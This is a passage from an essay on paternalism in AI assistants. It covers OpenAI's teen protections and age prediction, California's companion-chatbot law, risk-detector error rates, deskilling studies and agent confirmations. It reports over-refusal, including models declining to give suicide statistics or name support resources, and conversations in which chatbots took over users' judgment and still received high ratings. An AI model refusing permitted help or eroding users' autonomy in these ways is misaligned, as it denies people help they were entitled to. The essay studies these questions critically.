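OpenAI admits teenagers from age 13. In December 2025 it added principles to its Model Spec for users aged 13 to 17. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) lists four commitments: to put teenagers' safety first even when it conflicts with other goals, encourage support from people offline, be transparent, and avoid both condescending to teenagers and treating them as adults. The American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft.

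In August 2026 the company launched a separate version of the chatbot for this age group, which OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes. The main differences from the adult version are these:

| Subject | Aged 13 to 17 | Adults | Closest exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | No help with it; support, and in some cases an alert to a linked parent | No help with it; support, and optional safety settings | Protection of life |
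| Sexual, romantic or violent roleplay | Restricted | Teen limits don't apply | Immaturity |
| Affection | No romantic language and no suggestion that ChatGPT has feelings | Warmth, but nothing that undermines ties to other people | Immaturity for teenagers; loss of affiliation for adults |
| Risky viral challenges, extreme dieting | Extra limits | General safety rules only | Immaturity |
| Homework | Reminders that steer the user towards working it out | No reminders | Need for practice |

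The homework reminders have the clearest parallel in Nussbaum's work. When a teenager seems to be taking a shortcut on an assignment, ChatGPT can redirect her to a mode that guides her through the problem with questions and hints. Like the ten-year-old boy learning to read, she needs the practice and not just the answer. OpenAI mentions promising early gains in student performance but gives no figures in the announcement. Parents and teenagers can both choose hours when the study mode is on by default, which gives teenagers some say in how they work.

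Parents who link their ChatGPT account to a teenager's can set quiet hours and change some other settings, but they can't read the conversations. According to ConnectSafely, an online safety organisation, ChatGPT can alert parents when it detects signs of acute distress, including possible suicidal thoughts. OpenAI is adding alerts about eating disorders. An alert interferes more than a refusal does, because it tells someone else about a conversation the teenager may have thought was private. OpenAI accepts this for teenagers because parents are responsible for a fourteen-year-old and can act on what they learn.

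OpenAI's principles cover ages 13 to 17 as one group, which leaves little room for the gradual increase in freedom that Dixon and Nussbaum recommend. A single set of rules will probably seem too loose to the parents of some thirteen-year-olds and insulting to many seventeen-year-olds. Parents can adjust a few settings as a child gets older, but only if they have linked their account to the child's.

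OpenAI requires protections for minors, but as soon as users turn 18, those protections become an opportunity they can ignore. Adults can choose from a range of safety settings if they want additional support.

### Whether the protections work

Child safety experts doubted OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens from the start, saying the company must first prove it can be trusted (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*). In October 2026 Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, published tests of the teen version and found that its guardrails weren't working as OpenAI had promised (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*). In one case, an hour of conversation about self-harm produced no alert to the parents (Le Recul, 2026, *ChatGPT et les ados*).

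A missed alert is a serious kind of failure because a parent who has set up alerts may take silence to mean that nothing is wrong, though one case doesn't show how often alerts fail.

Eight state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) notes that the complaints share long identical passages and that many of the claims resemble those the states had recently settled with Meta. Oregon sued on 17 November, seeking at least $2.035 billion. According to Le Recul, all nine states accuse OpenAI of presenting ChatGPT as safe for minors when its protections fail. No court had ruled on these allegations by early December.

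The lawsuits also make OpenAI's motives harder to judge. In the Model Spec, OpenAI lists protecting itself from legal and reputational harm as a goal, alongside preventing serious harm to users. Like the park ranger who doesn't want to rescue the hiker, a company may refuse a request for its own sake. If it is worried about lawsuits, it has a reason to be stricter than its users' interests require.

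### California's law on companion chatbots

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 243 in October 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It covers companies that offer "companion chatbots", meaning systems that give human-like responses and can meet a person's social needs. The definition excludes programs that only do things like customer service, but it could well include a general chatbot that people also use for company.

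Some of the duties protect users of any age. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the company must disclose that the chatbot isn't one. The company must also have a protocol to prevent content about suicide and self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. So Californian law, like OpenAI's rules, protects life regardless of the user's age or competence.

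The other duties apply only when the company knows the user is a minor. It must tell the minor they are talking to an AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for them. The break reminders are among the mildest measures in this area, since the minor can dismiss them and keep talking.

These duties depend on what the company knows, so a company that never learns its users' ages owes them less. OpenAI has chosen to estimate ages anyway.

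### Guessing who is under 18

ChatGPT can't rely on the date of birth people give when they sign up, because children can lie about it. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains that the system also considers signals such as the general topics a person discusses, the times of day she uses ChatGPT and how long she has had the account. The system's estimate can override the date of birth she gave. It can also change, so an adult who has used the ordinary version for a year may be moved to the teen one.

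OpenAI concedes that the system makes mistakes. In March 2026 The Decoder reported, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that the system had classified about 12% of minors as adults. At that rate, some 12 million of the about 100 million minors who use ChatGPT each week would lack the teen protections. OpenAI may have improved the system since then. A parent who notices a mistake can't correct it directly, because only the teenager can verify his own age.

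Age detection can also make the opposite mistake and treat adults as minors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who were put in teen mode and objected that proving their age would invade their privacy. Such complaints show that the mistake happens, but not how often. Even a low error rate could affect many people. If roughly 700 million of ChatGPT's weekly users are adults, misjudging 1% of them would put 7 million in teen mode.

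Unless its age prediction improves, OpenAI can mistake fewer teens for adults only by mistaking more adults for teens. In December 2025 it said it would use the teen version whenever it wasn't confident about someone's age. This is defensible because a thirteen-year-old in the adult version may come to real harm, while an adult in the teen version loses some content but can get it back.

An adult who has been placed in the teen version of ChatGPT must submit a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country, to get the adult version back. She sends these to Persona, an outside company, which deletes them within seven days. OpenAI receives her date of birth or an estimate of her age but not the images, and it stops predicting her age once she has verified it. This answers part of the privacy complaint, but an adult who objects to giving any company an ID to use a chatbot usually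 has to accept the teen version.

Adults placed in teen mode can also object on principle, because limits on what teenagers can do are justified largely by immaturity, which these adults don't have. The system treats an adult as immature because her habits resemble those of younger people, even if nothing she has said or decided shows poor judgment. An official might similarly assume that a hermit is afraid of company.

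OpenAI defends age prediction as a way to "treat adults like adults". If the company couldn't tell adults from teenagers, it would have to apply the teen rules to everyone or the adult rules to teenagers, and either would be worse. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had already conceded part of the adults' complaint in October 2025, saying that restrictions meant to protect vulnerable people had made ChatGPT less useful and enjoyable for many users without mental health problems. He promised to relax them and announced that verified adults would be able to get erotic content.

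The Decoder reports that OpenAI's advisory board on well-being unanimously opposed the planned "Adult Mode" in January 2026, and that by March the company had postponed it indefinitely, though it said the feature was still coming. Part of the problem was that errors in age prediction might have given millions of teenagers access.

OpenAI also limits its promise to adults with the words "within the bounds of safety". The root rules still apply to users who verify their age and are exempt from the teen rules. Under the Model Spec, a forty-year-old who has proved her age to Persona with a passport and then asks about painless ways to die should get the same refusal as anyone else.

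## Whether the exceptions reach an AI system acting for a competent adult

When a forty-year-old woman asks an OpenAI assistant about painless ways to die, nobody at the company knows why. She may be in danger tonight, she may have cancer, or she may be writing a crime novel. English law would presume that she can make her own decisions. Nussbaum wrote her exceptions with parents, guardians and governments in mind, and a company that sells an AI assistant is none of these, so her reasons may not apply to it.

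*Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari 2023) applies the capability approach to AI systems, and its model covers only adults who are competent to decide for themselves. The model starts with all the combinations of functionings a person could achieve, given her resources, abilities and society. Some of these combinations keep her at or above a minimum in each basic capability on Nussbaum's list. Her considered values rank the combinations, though only partly, because she may have no way to weigh a better career against more time with her family. Her maximal life plans are the combinations that no other combination beats. In this model, an AI system may interact with her only if she can still achieve at least one combination that meets all the minimums afterwards and, for each of her maximal life plans, she still has an option that is at least as good by her own values.

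These conditions protect less freedom than Nussbaum would. An assistant could satisfy both conditions while hiding nine mediocre restaurants from a diner and showing him only the one he would have picked, although Nussbaum thinks he has lost some freedom. London and Heidari call the conditions necessary, not sufficient, so they could still object to the assistant, but only on other grounds.

They are stricter about paternalism. In their view, interfering with a competent adult for her own good is justified only if all of the following are true:

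- The helper knows what she would choose if she were well informed and acting on her own values.
- She is unaware of some fact that would change her choice.
- There is no way to tell her in time.
- The interference costs her less than her mistake would.

London and Heidari give the example of two friends talking on a subway platform. One wants to go uptown but absent-mindedly boards the downtown train, and the other drags him off it. Dragging him off is justified, but stopping the whole train wouldn't be. An AI assistant will rarely be in the friend's position, because it can usually show the user the missing fact. London and Heidari also expect helpers to misjudge other people's values often, and they warn against reading their account as a case for building paternalistic AI.

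### Incapacity and mistaken flags

A person's capacity to decide can vary with the decision and over time. When a woman in a manic episode wants to empty her savings, an assistant has a reason to be careful until she recovers, but it has no such reason when she wants to choose a film.

The hard part is recognising which users are at serious risk. Suppose a company has a million users, of whom 0.2% are at serious risk. Its detector flags 95% of the people at risk (its sensitivity) and correctly passes over 98% of everyone else (its specificity).

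| | At risk | Not at risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,900 | 19,960 | 21,860 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 978,040 | 978,140 |
| Total | 2,000 | 998,000 | 1,000,000 |

The detector finds nearly everyone at risk, but fewer than one flag in eleven is correct, because it also flags 2% of the much larger group who are not at risk. Its specificity would have to be about 99.8% for half the flags to be correct.

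These figures are made up, but the problem is real. OpenAI compares its system to tests for rare diseases, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The company accepts some false alarms to catch more real cases.

The example may even be generous. In *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026), one of the language models tested, working from English translations of recorded calls, found 16 of 18 high-risk calls and wrongly flagged 6 of the 42 others. At those rates the company in the example would flag about 1,800 people correctly and more than 140,000 by mistake. The test was tiny, and the number of mistakes is probably too high because the other callers to a crisis line are likely to be harder to tell from people at risk than ordinary chatbot users are.

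What a company may do with such flags depends on how much harm a mistake does. If a flag only adds a helpline number to the reply, 19,960 people lose a few seconds and some of the other 1,900 may get help. Sending the police to flagged users' homes would interfere with thousands of people who were choosing voluntarily, which a soft paternalist couldn't defend.

Failing to identify someone at risk can be far worse than raising a false alarm. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former health policy analyst who confided her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot before her death but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. Companies could let adults choose an emergency contact in advance, so that the company needn't decide for them whether to tell anyone. But someone hiding suicidal thoughts from everyone might not name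 anybody.

Caution can also keep help from people who need it. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026) describes a 2025 comparison by the research organisation RAND in which Google's Gemini refused to give the number of people who die by suicide in the United States each year, and ChatGPT refused to name good online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts. Companies have since replaced those models, but a system that reacts to the topic rather than the person can easily repeat the mistake.

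The forty-year-old's question is different from most because people who ask about painless ways to die are surely at risk far more often than 0.2% of the time, and a death can't be undone. A novelist who gets no answer can write a vaguer scene. A dying woman loses more, though the assistant can still talk with her about pain relief and what to ask her doctor. The best defence of the refusal is that the company can't tell these people apart. That defence doesn't assume she is incompetent, so it gives the company no reason to become cautious about helping her with her will.

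### Explaining instead of deciding

Two of the reasons Nussbaum gave in 2000 for health rules were that people find it hard to make informed choices and that learning enough would be a burden. A good assistant weakens both reasons. A man who wants to live on water for five days can ask what it will do to him, mention his diabetes tablets, and learn within a minute that the combination is dangerous. Once he knows, a company could justify stopping him only by appealing to the importance of health itself, which wasn't enough to justify fining the dietitian who eats badly.

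An AI assistant's explanations help much less with choosing safe milk, because no assistant can detect listeria in a carton on the shelf. The case for regulating dairies is therefore as strong as before.

A fluent explanation may also leave people feeling that they understand something they couldn't apply. A company that cared most about users being healthy would be tempted to overstate a risk or leave out an option it disliked. London and Heidari count it as deception to filter what someone knows in order to steer her choice, even when the aim is to benefit her.

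### Losing skills by using AI

Nussbaum's argument from practice has become more pressing for adults, because an AI assistant can do the reading, writing and arithmetic that used to maintain their skills. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 American adults. Some participants worked through a series of problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, and the others worked alone. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems.

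| Experiment | Solved alone after practising with AI | Solved alone after practising without it |
|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% |
| Fractions, with a test beforehand | 71% | 77% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% |

The gap in the first row is probably too large. The researchers dropped people who couldn't solve the easy practice problems, but weak participants who had the assistant could pass by copying its answers, so more of them stayed in the study. In the second experiment they screened everyone before the assistant appeared, and the gap fell to six percentage points.

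In that experiment, 61% of the people with the assistant said they had mainly used it to get answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who had worked alone. But the participants chose how to use the assistant, so the gap may partly reflect existing differences between them. The sessions lasted about 15 minutes and the final test came immediately afterward, so nobody knows whether the effect would last until the next day or build up over years.

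Other trials have had mixed results on whether the harm is general. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) compares several of them. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, software engineers who learned a new programming library with AI scored 17% lower on a quiz afterwards. In Contractor and Reyes's trial, 211 people took supervised tests, and access to an assistant raised their unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of that gain remained a week later. The gains were mostly among people who had asked the assistant to explain things.

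Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, tested whether people can keep their skills without anyone restricting the assistant. Their 704 participants practised fractions, some with an assistant and some without, and then took a six-question test alone. The assistant offered guidance by default and gave a full solution only on request. People who had practised with it did about as well as those who had practised without one (62% against 65%, a difference that could easily be chance).

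Between problems, some participants also saw messages about how much help they had been asking for and what that meant for their learning. The messages roughly halved the odds that they would ask for a full solution and raised their odds of answering a test question correctly by about half. The second result is uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.98 to 2.33, which just includes no effect. Offering extra points for using less help made no significant difference to either outcome.

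These results support offering adults practice much better than they support withholding help. Maier and colleagues cite earlier research in which withholding help discouraged weaker learners and made them more dependent, and in which people got around the restriction. Also, most adults who ask what 5/6 minus 1/3 is just want the answer, perhaps because they are halving a recipe, and forgetting fractions wouldn't take them far below any threshold.

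The best objection is that people may lose a skill gradually without noticing, and so without choosing to lose it. Maier and colleagues cite a study of students who practised with ChatGPT and didn't recognise that they had done worse as a result. This is a good reason to tell people about the loss. A user who sees that she asked for the full solution to nine problems out of ten can decide whether that matters to her.

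Withholding AI help is easier to justify when a skill protects someone else. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes a study of 19 experienced doctors in Poland who used AI to help find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, they found such growths in 28.4% of patients in the three months before AI was introduced and in 22.4% in the three months after. The study had no comparison group, so a change in the patients could explain some of the fall. If the doctors are losing the skill, a hospital could reasonably require them to do some examinations without AI to protect patients. The hospital should make that decision rather than the assistant, because stopping its help in the middle of an examination would not protect the patient.

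### An adult who asks to be insulted

Nussbaum's rule against humiliation applies most directly when a government uses the assistant. If a tax office's chatbot insulted taxpayers who had ticked a box requesting it, the government would be running the penny scheme with software instead of clerks.

A private AI assistant has more latitude than a government because a company doesn't speak for the public. The assistant can write twenty cruel heckles about a comedian's hair if he asks for them to prepare for a rough club.

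A man who asks to be told that he is worthless, because he believes it, is a different case. The company can refuse to have its assistant express contempt for him, as a community can refuse to enforce a degrading contract, without making his self-respect its goal. If he then asks when the first train leaves, the assistant should tell him. If it added a line about his worth to every answer for the next month, it would be managing his feelings rather than just controlling its own conduct.

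*AI Mimicry and Human Dignity* (2026) argues that chatbots imitate human language but lack the moral and rational capacities that real respect between people requires. If so, respect may not apply here at all, since a chatbot may be unable to humiliate anyone in the way a clerk can. But its designers can humiliate users through it, just as a government could insult its citizens with a recorded message. The article concludes that users may violate their self-respect by using chatbots. That would be a duty on the user, which Nussbaum's theory has no place for, and companies could hardly enforce it except by not letting anyone use their chatbots.

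### Confirming and refusing

An AI agent, which can send emails, move money and delete files as well as talk, might give up a capability on someone's behalf in seconds, which an assistant that only talks can't do.

Suppose a woman of 58 tells her AI agent to cash in her whole pension and send the money to her son, who is opening a restaurant. The agent could tell her how much tax she will pay, what she will have left to retire on and that she can't reverse the transfer, then ask her to confirm. It could instead refuse.

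A confirmation step works like stopping someone at a damaged bridge to make sure he knows the danger, which a soft paternalist would allow. It catches the user who misread a figure or meant to send only a tenth of the pension. Once she understands the transfer and confirms it, this reason for holding her back no longer applies. For a choice this large, a day's wait before the transfer would also catch some people who were acting on impulse. Refusing the transfer even after she confirms it requires an argument for overriding a competent adult.

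Mill's argument about future freedom is the most obvious basis for refusing, but it is weak here. She will be poorer and have fewer choices, but nobody will own her and she can still work. Refusing may not protect her money either, since she can ring the pension company herself. If the agent does refuse, how it refuses matters. *PsychoSafe* (2026) argues that a refusal affects a user's autonomy and sense of being understood, and recommends acknowledging what she needs, explaining the problem and pointing to alternatives. Here that might mean working out how much she could lend her son and still retire at 67.

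If an agent asks for confirmation before every action, people will soon click yes without reading, so it should ask mainly before actions that are expensive or hard to undo. A company can also abuse confirmation by making users confirm three times before they cancel a subscription and not at all before they start one.

### How a company differs from a state

Elected politicians changed Michigan's helmet law, and voters who disliked the result could vote them out. Users have no vote on what an AI assistant will refuse. *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (2026) argues that AI companies are morally responsible when chatbot use leads to harm, because they can monitor how people use their products and keep some control over those products after release. That seems right, and it gives companies a duty to prevent harm that their chatbots would help to cause. It doesn't give them authority over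 how users live, just as a barman's duty to stop serving a very drunk customer doesn't entitle him to check what the customer eats.

Companies also have a commercial motive, which can make them too indulgent as easily as too strict. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that might leave users less in control of their own lives, for example because the chatbot judged right and wrong for them. Such conversations were rare, but users gave them a thumbs-up more often than average. High ratings are therefore poor evidence that an assistant respects its users, and a company that trained its models on ratings alone could end up encouraging people to hand over their judgment.

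An AI system's mistakes can affect many people at once. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, note that more than a billion people use standalone AI systems each month. One company can apply the same mistaken rule in a hundred countries at the same time. This reach is also the main reason not to apply Claassen's argument about participation to assistants. A government that makes voting compulsory has to fine everyone who stays at home, but a company could remind only some users about an election, which might decide a close race.

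On the other hand, an assistant may know a lot about the person it serves. A government that fines people for not eating vegetables treats a careless eater and a dietitian alike. An assistant with a year of someone's messages could tell them apart, which seems to help with the requirement that a helper know what the person would choose. *Behavior Latticing* (2026) describes a system that infers people's motives from records of their behavior. The paper also warns that such systems could be used for surveillance, and that confident wording can hide how subjective the inferences are. It suggests letting users edit what the system proposes, which is sensible because the user knows best whether a guess about her values is right and is already in the conversation.

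The same knowledge makes it easier to change what people want. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) reports that personalised models persuade people more effectively than generic ones. *The Intercepted Self* (2025) points out that behaviour and preferences shape each other, and asks whether an assistant should preserve a user's existing preferences or encourage legitimate changes, and what would make a change legitimate. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants assistants to aim at functionings, because the easiest way to get a man to exercise may be to spend six months making him want to. He might be grateful afterwards, but his gratitude wouldn't show that he would have agreed beforehand, just as a long-term resident's contentment in an institution doesn't show that he is free.

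Most refusals by an AI assistant are mild because a user who dislikes them can switch to another assistant, which is much easier than emigrating to escape a law. But London and Heidari observe that people who rely on a system for things that matter to them become vulnerable to its faults. When an assistant has handled a woman's post, prescriptions and bank accounts for five years, leaving it will be hard, and switching won't help if the other companies have adopted the same rules. A refusal that is trivial today could become a real restriction as assistants become more useful.

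### Goals the user has set in advance

Laukkonen and colleagues, who include researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, make the most developed case for assistants that aim at how people's lives actually go. They think AI developers have concentrated too much on preventing harm and should also build systems that support human flourishing. They recognise the danger of paternalism and respond by distinguishing "consented guidance", in which a user authorises a system to help bring what she does now into line with her deeper goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which somebody else chooses the goals.

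London and Heidari give examples of restrictions that a person consents to. Before going out drinking, a man might install software that stops him sending messages until he is sober. An older woman who knows she is easily moved by stories about relatives in trouble might ask an assistant to cut off scam calls, or to block her from buying gift cards after one. They think such restrictions are permissible because the person starts them herself to guard against behaviour she can foresee, and because they are limited in time and extent.

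An assistant that keeps a recovering gambler from betting is aiming at a functioning, since he always had the opportunity not to bet. But he chose the goal, so respecting his choice is a reason to hold him to it. If the assistant always followed his latest instruction, he would lose the opportunity to bind himself, which matters a great deal to him. Pluralists have no objection either, since people with different values could use the same feature for their own goals, such as keeping a religious fast or finishing a novel.

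The difficulty arises when the gambler changes his mind. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026) contrasts people who expect temptation and value being bound with people who face uncertainty and prefer to stay flexible. The gambler is in the first group. A woman who told her assistant in January to get her out running every morning, and who has a sore knee in March, is in the second, because she has learned something new. Both will tell the assistant, in much the same words, to forget what they told it before.

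The right level of strictness is also hard to set. *SwitchTube* (2026) finds that when tools hold people to limits on their phone use, users easily get around weak enforcement but tend to abandon tools with strong enforcement out of frustration. It proposes making the strictness adaptable.

A reasonable arrangement is for the user to decide how he can get out of a goal when he sets it. The gambler could require a two-day wait to cancel the block, which is long enough for most urges to pass. The runner could require only a sentence of explanation. Begon thought that even a permissible slavery contract might need a clause letting the slave leave, and a promise to a machine might need one too. Without it, a rule the user made in January would still bind him in March, when he may know more.

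### Guidance without permission

People who set goals in advance already know their weaknesses. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* adds that people who don't see what is happening to them are unlikely to pay for either commitment or flexibility. So guidance that depends on consent may do least for the people who need it most, which is the sort of unfairness Arneson complained about. In Maier and colleagues' experiment, the people who asked for full solutions most often were less confident and enjoyed hard thinking less.

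A defender of guidance can add that no assistant is neutral. Somebody has to decide whether it first answers a maths question with a hint or the solution, and that decision will affect the habits of very many people. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports that people solving logic puzzles asked for more help when it was easier to get, and that those who asked did worse once help was removed. If the design shapes what people become anyway, the company might as well shape them well. Liu and colleagues compare an assistant with a mentor, who would notice after the third request that the student wasn't learning and stop giving answers.

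This is the strongest case for aiming at functionings without being asked, and it is right about defaults. When someone says she is studying for an exam, it is better to start with a hint than with the solution. But a default she can change with one sentence leaves her opportunity intact. The comparison with a mentor is less helpful than it looks, because the student went to the mentor to learn. An accountant who asked a stranger for the square root of 1,764 would be annoyed if the stranger refused to answer until she had tried it herself.

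The philosopher Jonathan Parry gives the deepest reason for stopping there. LSE's *Why Paternalism Is Wrong (When It Is Wrong)* (2026) summarises his view that competent people have a right to control how others may use their good, much as they control how others may use their bodies or property. On this view, someone who benefits a competent adult without properly consulting her is trespassing, even if the benefit is real. Parry's argument would apply to a company as much as to a state. It also explains why the recovering gambler's block is acceptable, but would not be if the company imposed it on a man who enjoys a weekly bet.

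Arneson would reply that a large enough benefit can outweigh a trespass. That may be true of a cigarette ban, because a government must pass one law for everybody and can't consult smokers one by one. An assistant talks to one person and can easily ask her what she wants, so guessing is hard to defend, particularly for a company that makes money from the answer and can influence what she will want next year.

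Asking doesn't work if the person can't answer, or if the answer would come too late. Suppose an agent that manages a man's accounts finds at night that someone with his password is sending his savings abroad. He is asleep, and the agent can't tell whether he ordered the transfer. It should hold the money and ask him in the morning. If he says he ordered it to pay for a boat in Croatia, the agent should send it.
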